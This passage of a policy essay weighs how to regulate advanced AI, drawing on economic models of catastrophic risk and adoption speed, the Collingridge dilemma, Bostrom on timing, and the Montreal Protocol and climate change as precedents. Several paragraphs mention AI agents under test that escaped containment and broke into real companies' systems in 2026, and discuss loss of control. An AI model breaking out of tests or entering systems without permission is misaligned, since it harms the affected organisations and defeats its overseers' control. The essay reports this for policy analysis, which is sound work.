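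One compromise is a small trial. If the government deployed the system at a hundredth of full scale, and the damage were also a hundredth as large, it would risk losing only 10 to learn the answer, and the plan would be worth about 89. Most sensible trials of new technology work this way. But if one escaped system could do all the damage, the trial would risk the full loss of 1,000, and the plan would be worth about −10. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time, so testing can itself be dangerous.

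### When the worst case dominates the sum

The loss of 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows what number to use for a real catastrophe. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed how much this uncertainty can matter.

If a loss of 1 has a probability of one half, a loss of 2 one quarter, a loss of 4 one eighth, and so on without end, the expected loss is infinite. This is because each possible loss adds one half to the total. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, because the probability of extreme losses falls too slowly for them to be ignored. If each doubling of the loss were ten times less likely than the one before, extreme losses would add very little to the total.

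Weitzman argued that the possible warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide has a fat tail, because scientists have limited data and are unsure even how uncertain they should be. He combined this with a common assumption in economics, that losing income hurts people more the poorer they are, with no limit to the harm as they approach having nothing. On these assumptions, there is no upper limit to what people should pay now to protect the future. Weitzman treated this result as a warning about cost–benefit studies, not as advice to governments to spend everything they had. Such studies can give almost any answer depending on how the economist treats the worst cases, which have the least evidence.

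William Nordhaus, the Yale economist whose climate models Weitzman was partly criticising, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He said Weitzman's result holds only if the tail is very fat, people are extremely averse to risk, and society cannot learn and act in time. He also objected that Weitzman's assumption implies that people would pay unlimited sums to remove a tiny chance of catastrophe, when nobody does this for asteroids.

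Nordhaus has a good case that society can learn and act on warming, because temperatures rise over decades and governments can tighten their policies as they go. The two sides dispute whether people could correct course in time with AI. But his other objection is stronger here, since Weitzman's own list of comparable nightmares included runaway computer systems, along with pandemics, asteroids and several more. A government can't use an argument for unlimited spending on every one of them to decide how to divide its money. The same argument could also support either restricting AI or developing it, since advanced AI might help to prevent a pandemic.

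### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that governments face even when nobody fears extinction. While a technology is new, they can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. By the time people understood smog and traffic deaths, they had built cities around driving.

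Sometimes the evidence of harm stays unclear even after a technology is widely used. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives social media as an example. When a car's brakes fail, investigators can usually blame the product, but researchers still disagree about which social harms social media causes.

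AI can become entrenched much faster than cars did. When a company publishes a model's weights, strangers copy them within hours and nobody can get them back. Makrehchi thinks treaties may be too slow to govern something that spreads this fast. Other parts of AI become entrenched more slowly. A hospital that starts using a chatbot to write letters can stop the next month, though this may be hard once it has dismissed the staff who used to write them.

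Because Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, he advised choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct easily. The automatic rules that Bengio and his colleagues propose are one attempt to do this. Legislators would agree on the rules before the industry had grown too powerful to regulate, but the rules would apply only if dangerous capabilities appeared. Their weakness is that they depend on somebody measuring those capabilities correctly.

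*Radical Optionality* proposes that governments prepare for a broad range of outcomes because nobody knows what abilities the most transformative AI systems will have. A government with trained inspectors and legal powers to halt a project can decide later whether to use them, but without that preparation it may be unable to intervene.

### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

Economists have recently built these ideas into models of AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy of many industries, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the industries that have adopted it can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes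 people more confident that it isn't.

The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. In one illustration, the technology starts with a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous, a disaster takes twenty years to appear on average, and half the industries using the technology cannot stop using it after a disaster. By the model's formula, the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous would fall to about 8 per cent after twenty years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after forty. Full adoption takes about forty years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and nearly sixty if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

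A more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly when the damage it could do in an industry would exceed what it produces there. One reason is that it does more damage if it goes wrong. Another is that its benefits grow so fast that most of them lie in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of the total. If the damage would be small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

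In the model, private companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, with dangerous industries going before safer ones. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax on AI would not correct the order, but a government could help by keeping AI out of the most dangerous industries until the risk had fallen.

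The forty-year figure is not a forecast. The model considers a disaster that damages industries but leaves society able to respond, rather than extinction. Its assumption about learning is also generous, because evidence arrives over time no matter how little anyone uses the technology.

Gans (2024) reaches a different answer in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* by assuming instead that people discover harm only by using AI, and that the more they use it, the likelier they are to notice. If they can stop using it afterwards, the best policy is often to adopt it everywhere at once and withdraw it if harm appears. This can be right even for someone who expects AI to do more harm than good, as long as they aren't too pessimistic. If people can't stop using AI, the best policy is more cautious, and may be partial adoption or none.

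Gans was mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. His case for speed seems reasonable for a customer-service chatbot, because its mistakes are visible and its owner can switch it off, but it doesn't apply to a system that might be impossible to switch off.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a society that chooses how long to use AI, which raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everybody. In the model, the best choice depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people as they get richer. If doubling someone's income is worth the same to them however rich they already are, they should accept a total extinction risk of about 33 per cent in return for very fast growth. If extra wealth loses its value only somewhat faster than that, the acceptable risk drops to 2 per cent or less, because people who are already comfortable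 would gain too little from more wealth to justify risking their lives.

If AI also improved medicine enough to halve death rates, even the cautious people in the model would accept a risk of about 25 per cent, because they consider dying of cancer and dying because of AI equally bad. Anyone who cares whether humanity continues would consider the second worse.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk*, Jones (2025) estimated how much it would be worth paying to make AI safer. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5 per cent of national income a year, if the spending worked. In most versions of his full model, it was worth spending at least 1 per cent of national income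 a year, even when he placed no value on future generations.

The two results are compatible, because someone can accept a large risk for a cure and still want to pay a lot to reduce that risk. Neither model shows how large the risk is, and the spending estimate also depends on how much the money would reduce it, which nobody has measured.

### Delay also has victims

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, taken seriously, forbids everything. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects and leaves others to die of the disease. Blocking nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Since every choice carries some risk of serious harm, including the choice to regulate, a rule against taking such risks gives no guidance. Sunstein thought people fail to notice this because they see only the dangers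 that are prominent at the time.

Sunstein's objection is strong against the Wingspread version but weak against the Rio wording, which calls for cost-effective measures and so already requires governments to consider what precaution costs. Sunstein accepted a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also count the risks created by the precautions. The safety cases that Bengio and his colleagues want fall between the Wingspread and Rio versions, since they put the burden of proof on developers but only for the most powerful systems. A regulator who demanded certainty from those developers would be open to Sunstein's objection.

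Nick Bostrom, who gave existential risk its usual definition, has made a case against delaying superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery, and rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure.

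His simplest calculation assumes that people alive now have forty years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance of surviving the launch, multiplied by 1,400, is more than 40. That is true for any risk of annihilation below about 97 per cent. This limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

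Bostrom then allows for safety research, which makes waiting more useful. In most of his cases the best delay is still no more than a few years, because waiting achieves little if researchers are learning almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if they are learning very fast. He favours moving quickly until the system is ready and then pausing, often for months or a few years, to study it before full deployment.

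In this calculation, Bostrom deliberately counted only people who are already alive. He warned in a note posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would matter to an overall judgement. Counting future generations can reverse the answer. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that, on a utilitarian view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

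The surgery comparison is also flawed because a heart patient decides for himself, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including people who would rather have their forty years. The plan to pause at the end depends on keeping a finished superintelligence contained while researchers examine it. The companies whose agents got out of their tests in 2026 could not reliably contain much weaker systems.

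### When restraint is hard to undo

Restraint can be irreversible too. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. A government might build a powerful system of surveillance to enforce it, and later governments might keep the system for other purposes. An exemption for national security could move the most advanced work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms went on improving during the pause, the end of it could bring a sudden jump in capability that left people no time to adapt. A brief moratorium could also harden into a permanent ban. (Critics of precaution often point to nuclear power and genetically modified crops as evidence that caution can be costly.)

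These dangers should be weighed against the dangers of AI. A permanent world dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, even if everyone survived. But the risk varies a great deal between policies. A law that requires companies to report accidents gives a government little power, and legislators can write an expiry date into it. A worldwide inspectorate with access to every large computer would be much harder to dismantle.

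Leaving AI unregulated would not keep power dispersed either. Bengio and colleagues fear that a few powerful actors could use advanced AI for surveillance and mass manipulation, and training the largest models already costs more than most organisations can afford. People who worry about concentrated power have reasons to distrust both a strict ban and an unregulated race.

### Resilience instead of prevention

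Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage and recover when something goes wrong. They think AI's risks are too hard to identify before people use it. They also reject the probabilities that others use in calculations like Bostrom's, because there are no past AI catastrophes to base them on.

They especially criticize what they call nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on publishing weights. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so the controls would have to become more and more intrusive. If the controls succeeded, many businesses would depend on the same few models and share the same weaknesses. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many computers ran Microsoft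 Windows.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that controls on nuclear weapons, unlike controls on AI, could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. It estimates that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best, so restrictions would gain only a few months. It recommends instead paying experts to find security flaws, helping hospitals and schools defend their computers, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help against human attackers even if AI stopped improving. The internet similarly became safer through better software and faster repairs, without limits on who could own a computer.

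They admit governments have done little of this. Building resilience requires money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order.

No amount of resilience would let humanity recover from extinction. Bengio and colleagues support stronger defences but expect AI systems eventually to be able to get round any that people build. Defenders would then need their own AI, which they could not rely on until researchers had learned how to make such systems safe.

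Narayanan and Kapoor reply that catastrophic loss of control is the most speculative of the risks they consider. They argue that no organisation would give a system serious power until it had behaved reliably in less important work, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual.

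The break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence for each side. Nobody had given the AI agents permission to enter real companies' systems, so a policy of granting power slowly would not have prevented the break-ins. But investigators found out what had happened, and the world recovered easily, as we would expect if early failures are small enough to learn from.

Both camps want whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and more technical experts in government, but they disagree about the open release of powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour it because it spreads power and gives defenders better tools, although they accept that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that policymakers should be ready to change course if AI develops differently from their own forecasts. But a government can't recall a model that thousands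 of people have already copied, whereas it can repeal a licensing law that proves unnecessary.

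## The ozone layer: a ban agreed before the worst damage

People who favour early action on AI can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a successful treaty in which governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. By then governments had much more than a theory to support their decision, though they still lacked proof of what was causing the worst losses. The popular account, in which they acted on a theory alone, is roughly true of the first American ban, in 1978.

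### How the chemicals destroy ozone

Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, because the alternatives were flammable or toxic. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners and spray cans, and spray cans became the largest use. CFCs hardly react with anything, so they do not break down near the ground. Air currents slowly carry them up to the ozone layer, 15 to 30 km above the Earth, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine.

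An ozone molecule (O₃) has three oxygen atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) removes one of them and then loses it again to a loose oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine can then react again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

Ozone loss is greatest over Antarctica. Each winter a ring of strong winds traps very cold air there, and clouds form in the stratosphere. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, explains that reactions on the cloud particles speed up ozone destruction when sunlight returns in spring.

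### An early ban on spray cans

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the basic theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. Other researchers had suggested in 1971 that each 1 per cent loss of ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year. Sunstein (2007) describes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* how the industry fought back. An executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative", and companies argued that another year's delay would do no harm.

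Many American shoppers stopped buying aerosols before the argument ended, and demand soon fell by more than half. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that it could "reasonably" expect to damage the stratosphere and endanger health, so the agency did not need proof. The following year the agency banned CFCs in non-essential sprays, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent.

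The United States acted on theory, but it banned the use that was easiest to give up. Companies went on putting CFCs into refrigerators and air conditioners. Most European governments settled for voluntary codes. Britain earned a lot from exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to the manufacturer Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI).

Enthusiasm then faded in America too. Estimates of the eventual ozone loss were shrinking, and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known what they knew now. A year later the government changed course and asked other countries to copy the aerosol ban, which would cost Americans almost nothing because they already had one. European officials accused the American government of "scare-mongering".

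In March 1985 the talks produced the Vienna Convention, a framework for research and information exchange that set no limits on CFCs.

### What the negotiators knew in 1987

Two months after the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen drastically every spring, which no model had predicted. Sunstein puts the decline between 1957 and 1984 at 40 per cent.

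CFCs were the obvious explanation for the ozone hole, but some scientists thought that changing winds had brought in air with less ozone, and others blamed the solar cycle. In 1986 the American chemist Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that reactions on polar clouds were freeing the chlorine. An expedition to Antarctica that year found unusually high levels of chlorine compounds, which supported the idea without ruling out the others. The diplomats largely set the hole aside and argued about models of global ozone loss.

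More than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The Americans had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 per cent and the Europeans had proposed a freeze. They compromised on a 50 per cent cut by 1998. They also agreed to freeze halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. During the talks, a NASA aircraft was flying from southern Chile into the ozone hole. On 16 September, the day the delegates signed, its instruments showed ozone dropping sharply just where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations) rose. The scientists announced their first findings about two weeks later.

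NASA's Ozone Trends Panel provided fuller confirmation in March 1988, when it concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone was also declining elsewhere. The panel reported six months after the Montreal negotiations ended, so Sunstein is wrong to list it among the studies that helped lead to them. It did help lead to two later commitments. DuPont promised within days of the report to stop making CFCs, and governments agreed in London in 1990 to eliminate them by 2000.

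Governments took costlier measures as the evidence grew stronger. They had a theory when they banned spray cans, a theory and an unexplained hole when they agreed to halve production, and something close to proof when they agreed to end it. Diplomats kept the hole out of their calculations, but it still mattered politically because the public could picture it and already feared skin cancer.

About ten years after the treaty, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Doomsday Déjà vu* called it a cautionary tale, disputing both the size of the threat and the claim that the cost had been small. Later evidence has weakened the objection about the threat, since the chemistry has held up and ozone has begun to recover as chlorine declines, but the cost is more open to debate.

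### What the treaty was worth to the United States

Officials in the Reagan administration disagreed about the treaty until economists compared its costs and benefits. Sunstein reproduces the EPA's estimates, in billions of 1985 dollars, along with the ozone losses it expected:

| | No controls | United States cuts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 (%) | 15.7 | 10.4 | 1.9 |
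| Ozone loss by 2100 (%) | 50 | 49 | 1.2 |
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The agency expected more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and 200,000 with a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. The President's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs.

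These estimates extend nearly two centuries ahead, and economists can greatly reduce such totals by giving future lives less weight. A later worldwide calculation, based on a 1997 Canadian study, estimated that the treaty would prevent only about 333,500 skin cancer deaths by 2060. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, the treaty would still have been worth more to Americans than it cost, although cuts by the United States alone would not have been.

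Sunstein's explanation of the treaty's success starts with the figures the United States had, which showed that it would gain from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. It therefore had little reason to free-ride, that is, to benefit from other countries' cuts without sharing the cost. It still needed other countries to make cuts in the long run, because if it had acted alone, growth in their emissions would have meant that almost no ozone was saved by 2100.

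When the *Environmental Law Reporter* published Sunstein's article in 2008, Daniel Magraw replied that cost–benefit analysis was unreliable and that the comparison with climate change played down important differences. A calculation can also influence officials without being why voters care, and many Americans had given up their spray cans years before the table existed.

### Why the treaty held

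Relatively few chemical companies made CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. DuPont's change of position made regulation easier. The company had cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986, when the ozone hole was in the news and research on substitutes was going well, it publicly supported an international freeze.

DuPont's motives are still unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company sold consumer goods and had a reputation to protect. It also stood to gain if its competitors had to give up CFCs while it sold the replacements. European officials suspected that American firms had already secretly developed substitutes. It seems more likely that the prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to develop them, in which case governments did not need to wait for a finished substitute before acting.

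DuPont warned that manufacturers might move to countries that had not signed. The treaty restricted trade to prevent this. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to stop exporting to them, unless the non-member could show that it was making the same cuts. A country that stayed out therefore lost customers and suppliers, and it lost more with every new member. Such restrictions were new at the time, according to the OECD.

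Poorer countries needed a different incentive to join. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90 per cent of its CFCs. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, during which they could increase their use up to a limit. In 1990 governments added a fund to pay for the change, including equipment, research and the transfer of knowledge about alternatives. China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, almost half of it carried over from earlier years.

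The rule for tightening the cuts probably contributed most to the treaty's success. Scientific and technical panels review the evidence at least every four years. If members cannot agree, a two-thirds vote can speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list, and the decision also binds those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country can refuse to ratify. Members later brought the end of CFC production in rich countries forward from 2000 to 1996. Without such changes the treaty would have failed, because chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising under the original 50 per cent cut.

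Members can leave after four years, but none has, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) found in a review of exit clauses.

### A slow recovery

Some CFCs last for a century or more, so the damage continued to grow after governments acted. The largest ozone hole on record appeared in September 2000, thirteen years after the signing. Since then, the level of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, the WMO. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

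A single year's ozone hole is poor evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes the difference to an unusually strong ring of winds. It reports that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

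Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of the chemicals, but the treaty exempts CFC-like substances that factories use as ingredients for other products. Negotiators allowed this because they expected only 0.5 per cent to leak and thought production would decline. A study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. These leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by around seven years.

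Some producers have also broken the ban. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Although the producers could hide their factories, instruments in other countries detected the gas in the air.

### Montreal as a model for AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to put the most advanced AI development under a single international body, cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. In its account, scientists discovered that CFCs were making a hole in the ozone layer, and the world agreed to switch to safer chemicals called HFCs. This leaves out years of resistance from the industry and most European governments, and the fact that governments agreed the treaty before scientists had proved that CFCs were causing the hole. HFCs spare the ozone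 layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments extended the treaty to cut them as well.

Other proposals resemble the Montreal Protocol in their design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and members could change both limits later. A related draft, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let members sell AI chips to each other but not to outsiders, much as Montreal's members stopped trading CFCs with non-members.

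AI production is concentrated enough to make this conceivable. Few companies train the largest models, they need thousands of specialised chips, and very few firms can make those chips. A country shut out of the chip trade would find it hard to catch up, at least for some years. In this respect, AI looks about as well suited to such an agreement as CFCs were.

Advanced AI looks much harder to replace than CFCs were. CFCs were useful because they cooled things safely and dangerous because they contained chlorine, so chemists could keep the cooling and remove the chlorine. Advanced AI is useful and dangerous largely for the same reason, its ability to plan and act well without help. Scher and colleagues would keep today's AI applications available, and narrow systems for tasks such as designing medicines might provide some of what companies hope to get from more general ones. But these would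 not be equivalent for customers who want a machine that can do any job.

More money is also at stake in AI. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while building more capable AI is almost the whole business of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The EPA expected the ozone treaty to cost the United States $21 billion in total, and large technology companies now spend far more than that on data centres every year, even after allowing for inflation. A leading AI company might still welcome rules that held back its rivals, as DuPont did, but it has no replacement product to sell once the rules take effect.

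A country that held back alone would also gain much less. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Even a government that took the danger very seriously could decide that so short a delay was not worth losing its lead. The drafters concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and that adopting it would mean giving up the United States' lead and some useful AI.

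Adjustable limits may be the easiest part of the Montreal Protocol to copy, though limits on AI would need more adjustment. A tonne of a given CFC does about the same damage whenever someone releases it, so governments could weight each chemical by its effect on ozone and add up the total. Training with 10^24 operations, however, will produce a more capable model next year than this year, because researchers keep finding better methods. A fixed limit on operations would therefore allow increasingly capable models. Scher and colleagues propose restricting some research as well, which is far more intrusive than anything in the ozone treaty. The limits also face Narayanan and Kapoor's general objection to controlling the spread of AI, which is that controls have to cover more and more people as training gets cheaper.

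A gentler approach would begin as the ozone talks did, with a framework agreement first and detailed limits later. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a framework convention on AI but want it to contain specific obligations from the start on matters where governments already agree. The Vienna Convention shows why that might be wise. It set no limits on CFCs, and governments agreed to limits two and a half years later partly because scientists happened to find a hole that frightened people while plenty of ozone was left.

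## Climate change: early knowledge and late action

Governments agreed to cut CFCs 13 years after chemists published the theory that these gases destroy ozone. Climate scientists gave governments a usable warning in 1979, and 47 years later the world is on course to release more carbon dioxide than in any previous year.

### Forty-seven years of warnings

Scientists knew in the late nineteenth century that carbon dioxide warms the planet, according to *A history of estimating global CO2 emissions* (Andrew). In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a small panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney to check the first computer models of warming. The panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The foreword to its report warned that a wait-and-see policy "may mean waiting until it is too late". Later research has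 narrowed the range but barely changed the central estimate.

In 1988 two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research for governments. Four years later, in Rio de Janeiro, governments signed a convention to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but it set no binding limits on emissions. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries accepted binding limits that would cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, while developing countries promised no cuts. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of that kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

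Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target and revises it every five years. Nobody can punish a country for missing its target or for leaving, and the United States has left twice.

| Year | Event | Fossil CO2 (billion tonnes a year) | Warming since the late 1800s (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | about 20 | 0.4 |
| 1988 | IPCC founded | 22.1 | 0.5 |
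| 1992 | Climate convention | 22.6 | 0.6 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24.4 | 0.7 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | about 35 | 1.1 |
| 2026 | – | 38.2 | 1.47 |

The emissions figures for 1988 to 1997 come from Statista, a data company, and the 2026 projection comes from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The warming figures up to 2015 are rough twenty-year averages. The last warming figure, from WMO's *State of the climate in 2026* (2026), covers only January to September, and a single year can be unusually hot or cool.

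Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, but peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia will push total emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes. In November the annual climate summit ended without a final decision because countries could not agree on a text that mentioned moving away from fossil fuels, as Matiashe (2026) reported in *COP31 Ends in Deadlock, Leaving Ethiopia To Pick up the Pieces*.

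### Why each country waits for the others

Economists explain much of the delay by free-riding. Imagine ten countries of equal size. Cutting emissions costs a country 3, and the cut is worth 1 to each of the ten, including the one that made it. A single cut therefore gives the world 10 for a cost of 3. This is what one country gets:

| | It cuts | It does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else cuts | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 |
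| The other nine cut | 10 − 3 = 7 | 9 |

If all ten countries cut emissions, each would get 7 instead of nothing. But whatever the others do, each country gains 2 by not cutting. The ozone treaty largely avoided this problem, partly because members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The Paris Agreement has no such restrictions. William Nordhaus has proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on imports from non-members. In the example, a country would be better off joining if the tariffs cost it more than 2.

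AI has far fewer producers, which should help. If the same benefit of 10 went to two big powers instead of ten countries, each would get 5 for a cost of 3, and both would hold back without a treaty. This is one reason a climate campaigner, writing in *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), thinks AI might be more tractable than climate change. It involves a handful of leading companies and a dozen or two states that matter.

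However, a country that burns less coal does not usually fear that its rival will use the extra coal to dominate it. If restraint in AI also gave the rival an advantage that set the restrained country back by 4, holding back would be worth 5 − 3 − 4, or −2, as in the climate example. Each tonne of carbon dioxide not emitted also helps a little whatever other countries do, whereas one AI developer's restraint may gain only a few months. The incentive to race is at least as strong among companies as among countries. According to a 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, the lack of federal rules leaves American AI companies with no incentive to slow down.

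### Sunk costs and distant benefits

Energy systems also change slowly because people have already paid for the old ones. Suppose electricity from a coal plant costs 7, of which 4 pays for building the plant and 3 for fuel and staff, while electricity from a new wind farm costs 5 in all. A country with neither should build the wind farm. But once the coal plant is standing, the 4 can't be recovered, and the owner can keep selling at any price above 3. Coal plants often run for forty years or more. The Global Carbon Project calculates that the world can release only another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Staying within that limit would mean closing many plants that still make money.

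Towns also come to depend on fossil fuels. Resources points out that places with coal mines or oil wells usually support the industry despite the pollution, because it pays good wages, royalties to landowners and taxes that fund schools.

AI hardware goes out of date much faster than power stations do, but the same economics apply. Training a large model is expensive and running it is comparatively cheap, so a company that has paid for training has a strong reason to sell the result. Investors have bet hundreds of billions of dollars on future AI profits. Local communities have barely begun to depend on the industry, and many American towns are fighting data centres. *Resources* magazine cites an estimate that local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of data-centre investment. It advises developers to win communities over with jobs and tax revenue. That is fair to the communities,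 but it would also give them a reason to defend the industry later, as coal towns do.

Another cause of delay is that the people who pay for cutting emissions are mostly not the people who benefit. Voters pay higher fuel taxes now, while many of the benefits go to people who are not yet born, or to people on low-lying islands who have emitted very little. Economists also discount future benefits, which makes them look smaller. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as only $52 today. At 1 per cent it counts as $370, so the choice of rate can decide whether a policy looks worthwhile.

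The choice of discount rate matters much less if the danger from AI is as close as some researchers fear. Damage of 1,000 ten years from now counts as 744 at 3 per cent a year and 905 at 1 per cent. Most of the people who made sacrifices to reduce the danger would also be protected by them. Politicians would still have to believe the warning. The sacrifices are also easier to see than the benefits, as they were with climate change. If a law prevents an AI catastrophe, voters will see only that nothing happened. They may also regret losing the medicines or income that the technology would have brought, whereas nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer, as the campaigner in *Notes from the other existential risk* points out.

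### Organised doubt

Oil companies understood the danger early. Exxon's scientists were forecasting warming by the late 1970s, and Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked the company's forecasts in 2023 and found most of them accurate. In public, however, the company stressed the uncertainty of the science. In 1998, soon after the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory partly as getting ordinary citizens to recognise the uncertainties in climate science.

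The strategy worked because companies could delay action without proving that the planet was not warming. If legislators think they should wait until scientists agree, a company only has to make scientists appear to disagree. Journalists who gave both sides equal time helped, because this could make a few sceptics look like half of the profession.

AI companies have behaved differently, though some have called for regulation in general while opposing particular laws. The heads of three leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Resources credits AI companies with pushing for years for federal intervention. But *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act while its chief executive was calling for global rules. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest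 models to test them for catastrophic risks, and the governor vetoed it.

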